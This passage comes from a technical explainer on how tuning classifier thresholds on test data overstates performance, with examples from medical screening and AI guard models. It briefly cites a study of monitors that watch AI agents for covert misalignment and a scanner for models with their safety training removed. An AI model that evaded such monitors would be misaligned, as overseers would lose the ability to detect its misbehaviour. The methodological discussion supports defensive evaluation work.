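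When a threshold is tuned on a large test set, the true false-positive rate is expected to exceed the reported one by a negligible amount. Goehausen and Sousa chose their headline threshold by maximising F1 with a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and reported a rate of 1.0% and a recall of 95.4%. They state that threshold selection does not affect this F1, but by their description, they chose the threshold on the same held-out predictions they scored. Their reported rates imply about 3,200 harmless cases, so the expected excess is only about 0.03 percentage points. With 200 harmless cases, it would have been half a percentage point.

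### The same correction in the conformal rule

The conformal rule prevents this overstatement by applying the limit to the expected true rate. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, the conformal risk control formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues becomes

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The left-hand side is the expected false-positive rate of a threshold at the boundary. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their procedure is identical to split conformal prediction for this kind of loss. The "+1" in the numerator counts the next harmless case as a false positive before its score is known, and the "+1" in the denominator adds that case to the total.

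With 200 harmless prompts and an α of 1%, the conformal rule allows at most one false alarm (k = 1), because 2/201 is 0.995% and 3/201 is 1.49%. Direct counting allows two. With 100 harmless prompts, direct counting allows one false alarm and the conformal rule allows none.

With this correction, one can validly choose a threshold on a data set and state its false-positive rate without further data, as long as the stated rate is α. The rate observed on the calibration data is still too low. In the example with 200 prompts, it is 0.5%, about half the expected true rate. The "+1" corrects the rate only on average across calibration sets. To control it for a particular calibration set, Tong and colleagues use the same binomial condition as Vovk.

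### Results that still need fresh data

The conformal rule does not guarantee how many attacks the classifier catches. If a developer sets the threshold using only harmless prompts, the recall measured on harmful prompts is correct on average for that threshold, because those prompts did not influence it. But a developer can easily bias this measurement by using the harmful prompts to choose the threshold, for example by trying several values of α and keeping the one with the most attractive recall, or by maximising F1 under a limit on false alarms. Class-conditional calibration also uses harmful prompts, to set the lower trust threshold, so the miss rate observed on those prompts is too low. In all these cases, the developer needs fresh harmful prompts to measure recall.

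Selective risk and answer rate depend on both kinds of prompt, and developers often use the two measures together to choose a cut-off. A developer who wants the highest answer rate with a selective risk of at most 5% will choose a cut-off whose observed risk is at or just under 5%, just as with a limit on false alarms. In the earlier calibration example, the cut-off of 0.80 had an observed error of 4.8%.

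Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a case of this in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*. They built a gate that either accepts a small language model's first answer to a mathematics problem or samples five answers and takes a vote. They chose the threshold that skipped the most votes while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy of always voting. On four sets of results with 400 problems each, the gate kept between 98.1% and 98.8% of that accuracy, just above the minimum each time.

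Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are optimistic, because they chose each threshold on the same problems they used to evaluate it, at exactly the point where the measured share crosses 98%. They also resampled the problems to get 95% confidence intervals, whose lower ends were between 76% and 86%, but they held the threshold fixed while resampling. The intervals therefore show how much the result varies with the choice of problems, but they don't correct the bias from choosing the threshold. Removing that bias would take a separate set of problems, or resampling that chooses the threshold again each time and tests it on the problems left out.

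### A worst case for every threshold

A developer who has only one data set can still limit the possible damage. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the difference between measured and true proportions at all thresholds simultaneously. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) gives the usual two-sided form. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured false-positive rate is within

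√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true rate at every threshold, where n is the number of harmless cases. The cases must be independent, but the scores can have any distribution. The bound holds however the developer picks the threshold, even if the aim is to find the most flattering one.

| Harmless cases | Largest error at any threshold, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points |
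| 10,000 | 1.4 points |
| 74,000 | 0.5 points |

The same formula bounds the error in recall, with n as the number of harmful cases. Trying more thresholds doesn't widen the bound, because neighbouring thresholds give almost all cases the same label and so have almost the same error. But the guarantee from Aldirawi and colleagues weakens as the number of candidates grows.

The inequality is far too cautious for low false-positive rates. If a developer sets the threshold as low as possible while flagging at most 2 of 200 harmless cases, the Beta distribution puts the true rate between 0.3% and 3.6% with 95% probability. The general inequality allows a rate as high as 10.6%, because its margin also has to cover thresholds that flag about half of all cases, where measurements vary most.

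*A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) proves a version of the inequality that adapts to the range of thresholds under consideration. With 1,000 harmless cases, it implies with 95% confidence that the measured rate is at most about 1.6 points below the true rate at every threshold whose true rate is 5% or less. The general inequality for errors in that direction allows 3.9 points, the same margin as Vovk's simpler formula. Even 1.6 points is too much for a 1% target, so the conformal rule or the exact binomial condition is better for a developer with a strict limit.

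### Comparing classifiers at their own best thresholds

Choosing thresholds on the evaluation data can also make comparisons between classifiers unfair, because it can raise some classifiers' results more than others'. The gain depends on how noisy the measurements are and how many different thresholds the scores allow. *Technical Note* (2011), a paper on ROC curves and the costs of errors, warns that the gap between the estimated best threshold and the true one may differ between classifiers.

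Suppose one classifier gives only a verdict, with no threshold to tune, and flags 15% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones. Its true Youden index is 0.05, and its measured index averages the same. A second classifier returns random numbers. If its threshold is chosen to maximize the index on a test set with 100 prompts of each kind, its measured index averages 0.084. The random classifier would therefore tend to win the comparison.

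Part of the gain from tuning can be real. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, F1 peaked near a threshold of 0.1 for two guard models, while the general-purpose model Gemma-3-it 27B gave nearly the same results at every threshold. Comparing all three at their best thresholds would correct for an unsuitable default of 0.5 in the guard models, but it would also give them more opportunity than Gemma to benefit from chance. Choosing each model's threshold on separate data would keep the real gain without the part due to chance.

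Comparing classifiers at the same measured false-positive rate is fairer. If they have no tied scores and each threshold is as loose as the limit allows, the true false-positive rate is expected to exceed the measured rate by the same amount for all of them, because (k + 1)/(n + 1) doesn't depend on the classifier. Recall can still rise by different amounts, since the same small increase in false alarms lets some classifiers catch more additional attacks than others.

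Small test sets can reverse a ranking even with this method. To compare their detector with competitors' published results, Goehausen and Sousa reset its threshold on each data set to match a competitor's false-positive rate. On a data set of 125 cases, the detector had an F1 of 80.2% at its general threshold, behind a competitor's 88.0%, but 91.9% at a matched false-positive rate of 0%. Some of the 125 cases were attacks, so at most 124 were benign, and the lowest threshold that flagged none of those would have an expected true false-positive rate of at least 0.8%.

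Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that choosing a threshold and scoring it on the same cases slightly overstates F1. Their main table has a further bias. For every competitor except Lakera Guard, the most widely cited commercial rival, it includes a matched comparison only if the new threshold improved their own detector's result.

AUROC avoids the bias from choosing a threshold because it doesn't require one. Every pair of one harmful and one harmless case counts towards it, whatever the result, so the measured value is right on average. In the example with four prompts, it averages 0.5 across the six possible orders, which is the true value for random scores. But if a developer uses AUROC to choose between models or prompts on the test set, the highest AUROC is too high on average, for the same reason that the highest of several F1 scores is.

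## How large is the overstatement in practice?

Medical researchers have studied this kind of overstatement since at least the 1980s and measured it much more carefully than AI researchers have. Many medical tests work like a safety classifier. A blood test or questionnaire gives a score, and anyone whose score reaches a cut-off tests positive. Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate.

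### Simulated studies of medical tests

*Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) simulated studies that choose the threshold with the highest Youden index and report accuracy on the same people. With true sensitivity and specificity of 84%, studies of 40 people reported about 90% for both, and studies of 200 reported about 86%. The two bell curves described earlier also have 84% sensitivity and specificity at their best threshold, and the large-sample approximation gives a similar overstatement with 200 cases.

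At a given sample size, the shape of the score distribution made little difference. Leeflang and colleagues also tried three ways to reduce the bias: assuming a particular distribution for the scores, leaving out one person at a time, and smoothing the ROC curve. The more robust methods had less bias but did worse when their assumptions were wrong, and good estimates still needed a large sample.

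Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect using real questionnaire data. The PHQ-9 has nine questions and is scored from 0 to 27. They pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies, of whom 10% had major depression according to a diagnostic interview. They treated this pool as the whole population, in which a cut-off of 8 had the highest Youden index, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies of each of four sizes from the pool and chose the best cut-off in each one.

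| People per study | Average number with depression | Error in sensitivity | Error in specificity | Error in Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | +6.4 points | +0.6 points | +7.0 points |
| 200 | 20 | +4.9 points | −0.3 points | +4.6 points |
| 500 | 51 | +2.2 points | 0.0 points | +2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 102 | +1.8 points | −0.6 points | +1.2 points |

The last column is the sum of the two before it. Some of the extra sensitivity could be real, because a study that chooses a cut-off below 8 catches more people with depression. But no cut-off has a higher Youden index in the population than 8, so the error in the index is all overstatement. When every simulated study used a cut-off of 8 instead of choosing its own, average sensitivity and specificity were within 0.8 points of their true values at every study size.

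Sensitivity rises more than specificity because depression is the rarer class. In a study of 100 people, 10 of whom have depression, catching one more case raises sensitivity by 10 points, while one more false alarm lowers specificity by about one point. A cut-off that happens to catch one extra case can therefore be chosen even if it adds several false alarms.

Only 17% of the studies with 100 people found the true best cut-off, and the selected cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21. With 1,000 people, 33% found it, and the range was 5 to 11. Real studies are usually closer to the smaller size. The 100 studies in the pool had a median of 194 people, 28 of them with depression, and their best cut-offs ranged from 3 to 18. Levis and colleagues show that chance can produce much of this variation even when every sample comes from the same population, although researchers often take such differences as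 evidence that each group of patients needs its own cut-off.

An earlier study did the same with the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, using data from 13,255 people. According to Levis and colleagues, choosing the cut-off on the sample overstated sensitivity by an average of 7 points with 100 people and 1 point with 1,000. Samples of 1,000 found the true best cut-off 71% of the time, more than twice as often as with the PHQ-9, but the overstatement was about the same in both studies, so how often samples find the best cut-off is a poor guide to how much they overstate performance.

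### A scanner tested on 14 models

Evaluations of AI safety tools can be much smaller than these. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner that checks whether someone has removed or weakened an open model's safety training. The scanner runs 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the model and measures how far apart the two groups' activations are, in standard deviations. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.0. Messenger set these thresholds using the same 14 models used to evaluate the scanner.

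To check the thresholds, Messenger left out one model at a time, set new thresholds using the other 13 and classified the model left out. The scanner got 10 of the 14 right, or 71%. The pass threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model was left out.

The in-sample figure is less clear because one of Messenger's charts conflicts with the paper's table of results. The chart shows 100% of models classified correctly at any pass threshold from 3.5 to 4.5, though Messenger warns that this reflects tuning on the same models. In the table, three of the 14 models get a verdict at the published thresholds that differs from their label, so only 79% are correct. One of the three, DarkIdol, which was fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, has a separation of 5.45, so it would pass at every threshold in the chart's range.

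According to the table, tuning let the scanner classify one more model correctly, a gain of 7 percentage points rather than the 29 the chart suggests. Even that gain is debatable. The model is a Llama model with its refusals removed, and its correct rating is listed as a warning. When the thresholds were set without it, the scanner rated it critical, which seems fair for a model that complied with 93% of harmful requests. A sample of 14 is also too small to measure either figure well, since 10 correct out of 14 is compatible with a true accuracy from 42% to 92%.

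The scanner's scores are also biased upward before any threshold is applied, because it chooses the layer and the direction in the model's activations that best separate the 16 pairs, then reports the separation on those same pairs. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37, which is above the 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95 that Messenger got by resampling the pairs. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval, which would put four of the six instruction-tuned models that pass below 3.5.

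### GuardNet's fifty test cases

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho et al., 2026) describes a detector of jailbreaks and malicious instructions that averages the scores of three small neural networks. On a test set of 50 cases written by a language model, its F1 was 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. On 200 cases from a public benchmark that the detector had never seen, its F1 was 0.714.

The developers warn against tuning a threshold on the final test set, but they don't fully follow this advice in their own figures. The 0.92 is the best result from trying many thresholds on the 50 cases, and the 0.714 is the best from doing the same on the 200 new cases, where the best threshold was 0.80. With the threshold left at 0.65, F1 on the new cases would be at most 0.714.

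The threshold explains only part of the drop from 0.92 to 0.714. AUROC also fell, from 0.947 to 0.747, so the detector was much worse at ranking the new cases. The developers acknowledge that the language model that wrote the 50 cases may have reproduced publicly known attacks, which would make the cases easier for the detector. They also used the 50 cases to compare at least eight versions of the detector, and the final version is the one with the highest F1.

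Even an F1 of 0.714 is only 0.047 higher than flagging every case would achieve. The paper's error rates imply that half of the 200 cases are harmful, so flagging every case would give perfect recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.667.

### What "optimal F1" means in model comparisons

Some papers report every model at its best threshold. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which introduced Google's guard models of that name, gives an "optimal F1" for models that output probabilities and an ordinary F1 for models that output only a verdict. It mentions no separate data for choosing thresholds, so the optimal F1 is presumably the highest F1 at any threshold on each test set.

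On two public benchmarks, ShieldGemma 9B's F1 averages 4.3 points higher than that of WildGuard, a guard model that gives only verdicts. The benchmarks contain 1,680 and about 10,000 prompts, so luck in choosing the threshold probably explains little of this lead. Fitting a threshold to each benchmark could explain more, because it adapts ShieldGemma to that benchmark's mix of prompts and definition of harm, while WildGuard has one fixed operating point. An operator who must use one threshold for all traffic would not get the full benefit.

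Not all the other models in the comparison got the same treatment. For OpenAI's moderation service on one of the benchmarks, the paper lists an F1 of 0.254 and an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.588. This area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. If no threshold gave an F1 above 0.254, the area could not be more than about 0.32. The 0.254 must therefore come from a threshold that was not tuned for this benchmark. The paper took its competitors' results on public benchmarks from earlier publications, which may explain the mismatch.

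Neves and colleagues' comparison on the 200 new cases has a similar problem. They list an F1 of 0.137 for one competing classifier and 0.000 for another, and describe these as the highest values from trying many thresholds. A low enough threshold would have flagged every case and given both classifiers an F1 of about 0.667. AUROC is a fairer measure of GuardNet's advantage. GuardNet scores 0.747, compared with 0.574 and 0.600 for those two classifiers.

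Other evaluations set the threshold before testing. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) chooses the threshold with the best F1 on validation data and keeps it fixed for every test set, including those with unfamiliar kinds of attack. But it takes recall at low false-positive rates from the ROC curve of the test data, so those figures show what a detector could achieve if someone already knew the right threshold for the test set.

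Goehausen and Sousa use one threshold for every data set in their main results. They also calculate the threshold that would have given the target false-positive rate on each source of data alone. If these thresholds differ widely, the single threshold is badly set for some sources. Using a separate optimum for each benchmark would hide this problem.

### When tuning corrects a bad default

Leaving every threshold at 0.5 would avoid selection bias, but 0.5 is only a convention and can understate what a model can do. *SEA-SafeguardBench* makes this argument about the two guard models whose F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.1. The benchmark has 21,640 prompts and responses, so chance is unlikely to explain the peak. For GuardNet, the better threshold was above 0.5 on both test sets.

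The best threshold on a benchmark also depends on how its creators labelled the data. Annotators for SEA-SafeguardBench could label an item as safe, sensitive or harmful. The evaluation counts sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. The models often scored sensitive items as clearly safe or clearly harmful, and rarely in between. An operator who wanted to block sensitive prompts would count them as harmful and might need a different threshold. The gain over a threshold of 0.5 is real for this benchmark, but an operator would have to confirm it on data labelled under their own policy.

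Tuning the threshold sometimes makes little difference. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a version of ShieldGemma that moderates images. Its developers applied "optimal thresholds" to their model and to Gemma 3, the model they built it from, but not to GPT-4o mini or the guard model LlavaGuard. They don't state which data they used to choose the thresholds. The test set has only about 500 images for each of three types of harm, so choosing thresholds on it could have seriously overstated the results. However, they report that using the model's plain "yes" or "no" answer instead of a tuned threshold lowers F1 by only 0.8%. The model's F1 is 2.7 to 27.7 points higher than GPT-4o mini's, depending on the type of harm, so the tuned threshold can't explain the lead.

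### Re-selecting thresholds for chest X-rays

The best evidence that tuning thresholds on the evaluation data can be harmless comes from a medical AI system. In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) tested a chest X-ray model on 1,047 images from a hospital network in India. For each condition, they chose the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity on those images, then reported the model's performance on the same images.

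They then checked the effect with three-fold cross-validation, choosing thresholds on two thirds of the images and testing on the rest. Specificity changed by at most 0.008 and sensitivity by at most 0.038, so they concluded that the choice of thresholds had a negligible effect in practice. The table shows their sensitivities as numbers of X-rays.

| Condition | X-rays showing it | Found, thresholds tuned on all images | Found in cross-validation |
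|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 54 | 45 | 45 |
| Fracture | 37 | 23 | 23 |
| Displaced organs in the chest | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Free air in the abdomen | 27 | 24 | 23 |

The total difference in sensitivity is one X-ray out of 148, which is less than we would expect from the PHQ-9 results. Simulated PHQ-9 studies with about 20 depressed people overstated sensitivity by 4.9 percentage points, and those with about 50 by 2.2 points. Similar errors here would amount to roughly one X-ray per condition.

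But the check is too small to rule out errors of that size. Finding 23 of 27 cases is compatible with a true sensitivity from 66% to 96%. Ranjit and colleagues left out a fifth condition, badly placed tubes and lines, because they considered its 38 positive cases too few for stable thresholds. Three of the four conditions they tested have even fewer.

The study's design also favours a small effect. The developers had trained the model on other data, so the evaluation images determined only one number per condition. A developer who also used these images to choose between models or instructions would have more opportunities to benefit from chance.

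### What makes the overstatement large

The overstatement depends more on the number of cases in the rarer class than on the total. In the PHQ-9 data, the Youden index was 7 points too high with about 10 depressed people per study and about 1 point too high with 100. The overstatement for a rare type of harm can therefore be as large on a big safety benchmark as on a small one. ShieldGemma's test set has 4,500 examples, but only 239 are harassment. If a benchmark of that size had 10 examples of some other harm, tuning a threshold for that harm on the benchmark could overstate recall by several points.

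Trying many different settings usually overstates performance more than trying many thresholds, because neighbouring thresholds share nearly all their errors, while two wordings of an instruction can be wrong about different cases. Suppose a developer tests 15 wordings on 100 harmful prompts, and each wording has a true recall of 80%, with a standard error of 4 points on the measured value. If the errors were independent, the highest measured recall would average about 87%. Real wordings share many of their errors, so the actual overstatement would be smaller.

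*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) compares 15 such wordings for models that judge whether images and text are safe. The researchers chose a wording by its recall at a given false-positive rate on training data rather than the test set, so this choice couldn't inflate their test results.

If performance is nearly flat around the best threshold, as it was for the detector that Goehausen and Sousa tested, choosing the luckiest threshold raises the measured performance only slightly. But this applies only to the measure that the developer maximised. The simulated PHQ-9 studies that chose a cut-off of 5 or less reported specificities 16 to 17 percentage points below the population's specificity at a cut-off of 8, and those that chose 11 or more reported specificities 9 to 11 points above it. Two studies of the same population could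 therefore report false-positive rates about 25 points apart, even though each had chosen what looked like the best cut-off.

A strict limit on false alarms makes the problem worse because only a few cases then determine the threshold. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) evaluates systems that watch AI agents for hidden misbehaviour. With its 164 tasks, a 5% false-positive rate allows about eight false alarms, and a 1% rate allows about two. The main comparison uses 5% because sampling noise would dominate the detection rate at 1%.

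Eight false alarms in 164 harmless cases give a reported rate of 4.9% and, by the earlier formula, (k + 1)/(n + 1), an expected true rate of 5.5%. Two false alarms give 1.2% and 1.8%. The difference is about 0.6 percentage points in both cases, which is about an eighth of the higher reported rate and half of the lower one.

Differences between data sets can matter far more than any of this. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance* also set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on training data and applied them to a different benchmark. With one way of choosing the wording, the actual rates ranged from 0.4% for one model to 52.1% for another. Averaging the scores from all 15 wordings narrowed the range only to 2.6% to 27.0%.

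## What must be fixed before calibration, and how should scarce data be divided?

A conformal threshold's guarantee holds only if the developer hasn't used the calibration cases to shape the scoring rule. But labelled cases are expensive, so developers are tempted to use the same ones for several purposes.

### Choices that use up calibration data

Before calibration, a developer must fix the model, the wording of its instructions, the layer where a probe reads activations, the formula for the score, the sampling temperature and the number of runs to average. Comparing options for any of these on the calibration set weakens the guarantee. Trying several values of α and keeping the one with the best recall also weakens it.

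The constant used in temperature scaling can usually be fitted on the calibration cases, because the scaling keeps the cases in the same order. Fitting it there would matter if the developer then averaged the rescaled scores with another model's.

Developers can easily overlook how removing cases affects calibration. Suppose a developer reviews the highest-scoring of 1,000 harmless prompts and deletes five that seem mislabelled. With an α of 1%, the threshold drops from the 10th-highest of the original scores to the 14th-highest. If the five prompts were harmless after all, the expected false-positive rate rises from 1.0% to 1.4%. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) proves that a rule for dropping cases carries a selection penalty only if the developer chooses it on the calibration sample rather than on separate data. Reviewers can avoid the problem by checking every label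 without seeing the scores.

Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the whole scorer before calibration and recalibrating on new legitimate emails after any change to the model or its instructions. An operator with little data could instead rescore the old calibration set, if nobody used results from that set to decide on the change.

### Picking the best of five valid thresholds

Suppose a developer has 99 harmless calibration prompts, sets α to 1% and is choosing among five wordings of a judge's instructions. The conformal threshold for each wording is the highest score among the calibration prompts, which gives each wording an expected false-positive rate of 1%. Assume that the wordings are equally good, produce the same distribution of scores and make independent errors. The developer picks the wording with the lowest threshold because it catches the most attacks. That threshold is lowest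 only because the calibration prompts happened to score low under that wording, so the wording also has the highest true false-positive rate of the five.

With five wordings, the chosen one is expected to flag 2.3% of harmless prompts, so coverage is 97.7% instead of 99%. The rate would be 1.5% with two wordings and 2.9% with ten. A calibration set of 1,000 prompts reduces the rate for five wordings to about 1.4%. The effect is smaller in practice because real wordings share many of their errors. Measuring recall on fresh attacks doesn't remove it, because each wording's recall still depends on a threshold from the shared calibration set.

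Coverage can fall much further if the system picks a procedure separately for each input, for example by acting on whichever of several guard models returns the smallest prediction set. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. In a version with ten procedures, one chosen at random for each input returns an empty set, and the other nine return every label. Each procedure has 90% coverage, but the smallest set is always empty, so its coverage is zero. If the ten procedures returned empty sets independently, each 10% of the time, the smallest set would contain the true label for only 35% of inputs.

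Their remedy is to make the choice partly random. If no procedure is more than twice as likely to be picked as under a uniform random choice, the error rate at most doubles, so running every procedure at α/2 restores the guarantee. Always taking the smallest of K sets requires running each procedure at α/K, the Bonferroni correction. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) divides α among several scores and keeps only the labels that appear in every score's prediction set.

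### How much coverage a single choice can cost

Choosing one procedure for all inputs is less risky. Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets*, prove that choosing among K procedures on n independent calibration cases reduces the guaranteed coverage by at most about

(√(ln(2K) / 2) + 1/3) / √n

The limit grows slowly with the number of procedures. With 1,000 cases, it is 4.4 percentage points for five procedures and 6.2 for a hundred. It holds regardless of how the developer chooses among them.

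The actual loss of coverage is usually smaller than the bound allows. In *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) simulated the choice among regression models that each used a random tenth of 300 input variables. They set a 90% coverage target, used 100 calibration cases and kept the model with the narrowest prediction intervals. Coverage was 89.9% with two candidates, 85.9% with 50 and 82.8% with 800, where the bound would allow a fall to 68%. In a test closer to safety classification, with ten labels, 150 calibration cases and 14 to 38 candidates, coverage stayed between 88.2% and 89.4%.

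They also compared corrections on real data about protein structure, with 400 candidates and 500 calibration cases.

| Method | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.1% | 13.6 |
| Lower α by the amount of the bound | 99.2% | 19.8 |
| Choose on some cases, calibrate on the rest | 90.2% | 14.4 |
| Include the new case in the choice | 89.9% | 14.2 |

Lowering α by the bound is far too cautious for a safety threshold. With a 1% target and 1,000 cases, the correction exceeds the target, so the system could never flag anything.

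Using separate data for selection and calibration restores the full guarantee, and *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026) points out that this needs no correction for the number of candidates. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) uses three samples: one to set provisional thresholds, one to compare the scores at those thresholds and one to calibrate the chosen score. A bad choice on the selection data makes the final sets larger than necessary, but they remain valid. Splitting is least efficient when data are scarce. In one of Liang and colleagues' simulations with 200 candidates, splitting produced intervals 12% wider than their own method's with 50 cases, but only 1% wider with 600.

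Their method uses every case both to choose the model and to set the threshold. For each possible label, it adds the new case with that label to the calibration set, chooses the model and threshold on all n + 1 cases, and keeps the label if the new case's score is within the threshold. This treats the new case the same way as the others, so the ranking argument holds again. With two labels, the system makes the choice only twice per prompt. But it has to score every prompt with each candidate it might choose, which takes a lot of compute if the candidates are language models. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) considers leaving the new case out to save computation, and predicts a coverage loss that is often of order 1/n if replacing one case barely changes the scores.

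For a limit on false alarms, the exact binomial condition gives a more practical correction. A developer might have 1,000 harmless prompts and want 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 1%. With one wording, the developer can set the threshold at the 5th-highest score. To choose freely among five wordings, the developer allows each a 1% chance of failure instead of 5%, which moves the threshold to the 3rd-highest score. The developer could instead choose a wording on 500 prompts and calibrate on the other 500, with the threshold at the 2nd-highest score in the calibration half. A wording's expected false-positive rate is about 0.3% when all 1,000 prompts are used for both steps, before any effect of choosing among the wordings, and 0.4% when they are split, so neither method has a large advantage.

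*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) simulated a three-stage filter and calibrated every stage on the same 1,200 cases. The paper found that reusing data this way may cause no detectable failure when the data are benign, but its guarantees do not cover such reuse. A developer who reuses data and sees no problem therefore has little evidence that the threshold is safe.

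### Why a test set wears out

A developer who sees a test result, changes the classifier and tests again is using the test set to make choices, even without training on it. This is riskier than comparing a fixed list of candidates, because each new version can build on chance patterns in the test set that earlier results revealed.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this in *The reusable holdout* (2015). They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases with 10,000 variables and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then selected variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored about 63% on the holdout set because it added up the variables' tiny accidental correlations with the labels.

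Their solution is an algorithm that controls the developer's access to the holdout data. When the developer requests a result, the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two figures agree within a tolerance, to which random noise is added, the algorithm returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, the developer can no longer use the holdout set. The number of holdout cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests and roughly with the square root of the budget. In the experiment with random labels, the algorithm correctly reported an accuracy of about 50%.

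The method suits measures such as accuracy, where an error of a few points is tolerable. With a thousand cases, the tolerance and noise would be too large to measure a 1% false-positive rate. A small team can get much of the benefit by recording every look at the test set and leaving part of it untouched until the classifier is final.

### Dividing 1,000 labelled cases

Suppose a developer has 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts, wants to choose among several wordings, and needs a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The simplest plan is to use separate sets. A one-sided threshold needs no harmful prompts for calibration, so the two classes can be divided differently.

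| | Tuning | Calibration | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Harmful | 200 | 0 | 300 |

The developer picks a wording on the tuning set, sets the threshold on the calibration set and measures recall once on the test set. With 300 harmless calibration prompts, the developer sets the threshold at the 3rd-highest score for the average guarantee, or at the highest score for 95% confidence. An equal three-way split would leave about 167 harmless prompts for calibration, too few for 95% confidence at any threshold.

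This plan makes tuning and testing less precise. A hundred harmless prompts are too few to show which wording is best at a 1% false-positive rate, so the developer would have to compare wordings by AUROC or at a higher false-positive rate. If true recall is 90%, an estimate of it from 300 harmful prompts has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

Nested cross-validation uses every case for testing. The developer divides the data into five parts, sets one aside, chooses the wording and threshold on the other four, and measures performance on the fifth. If the choice involves training a model, it needs its own cross-validation within those four parts. After doing this for each part, the developer averages the five results, then repeats the whole selection procedure on all 1,000 cases to get the version for deployment.

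The average of the five results is a nearly unbiased estimate of how well the procedure does with 800 cases. It doesn't measure the performance of the deployed threshold, which has not been tested on unused data, and it doesn't bound the false-positive rate. The results also share most of their data, so the spread between them is not a reliable error margin. Repeated fitting can take a lot of compute for a trained model, but it takes almost none for a language model with fixed wordings, because the developer can score each prompt once per wording and reuse the scores.

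Cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk introduced, is useful when the developer also has to train the classifier on the same cases, as with a probe. The developer divides the data into parts and trains one probe for each part on all the others. Each probe scores its own left-out part and every new prompt. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of harmless cases that score at or above the new prompt) / (n + 1)

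where each comparison uses the probe that didn't train on that harmless case.

Every case now serves for both training and calibration, but the guarantee is weaker. The comparisons come from different probes, so they may not fit into one ranking. Case A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, 2021) proves that, even with such cycles, the error rate is at most 2α plus a small term that depends on the number of parts. With 500 harmless cases, five parts and an α of 1%, the guaranteed limit is 3.6%. Leaving out one case at a time, as the jackknife+ does for numerical predictions, reduces the limit to 2% but requires 500 probes.

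In practice the error rate is usually close to α, because removing a few cases rarely changes a model much. An operator who needs a proven 1% limit is still better off with a separate calibration set. Without one, the operator also has to run all the probes on every prompt, which is practical for probes but not for large models.

A bootstrap correction estimates the overstatement and subtracts it. The developer chooses the wording and threshold on all 1,000 cases and records the result. The developer then draws 1,000 cases with replacement, repeats the entire choice on the draw, and measures the chosen version on both the draw and the original data. The difference between these two measurements, averaged over a few hundred draws, is the estimated overstatement. Suppose the Youden index is 0.71 on all the data, and the versions chosen on the draws average 0.73 on the draws and 0.70 on the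 original data. The estimated overstatement is 0.03, so the corrected index is 0.68.

A bootstrap correction uses all the data and is easy to add to an existing evaluation, but it offers no guarantee. Each draw contains about 63% of the original cases, so the original data isn't an independent test of the settings chosen on that draw. The correction therefore tends to be too small when the developer has tried many settings. It also fails if the developer repeats only the choice of threshold on each draw and keeps a wording chosen earlier on the same data.

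### Why pooled cross-validation scores are still in-sample

In ordinary cross-validation, each case gets a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. Developers often pool these scores, choose the threshold that does best on the pool and report the result as held-out performance. But only the scores are held out, because the developer used every label in the pool to choose the threshold.

A fixed guard model needs no training, so the pool is the full data set, and choosing a threshold on it is the same as tuning on the evaluation set.

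Yang and colleagues chose the threshold of their gate for mathematics problems on pooled cross-validation scores. They also compared three kinds of gate and highlighted the best one for each set of results, so they made a second choice on the same data.

The fix is to choose each part's threshold using only the other four parts. Reusing the pooled scores leaves a small leak, because the models that scored those four parts were trained partly on the fifth. Strict nesting avoids this by retraining those models without the fifth part. Pooling also mixes scores from five models that may use different scales. The deployed model is a sixth, trained on all the data, so a threshold that suits the pool may not suit it.

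### Keeping related cases together

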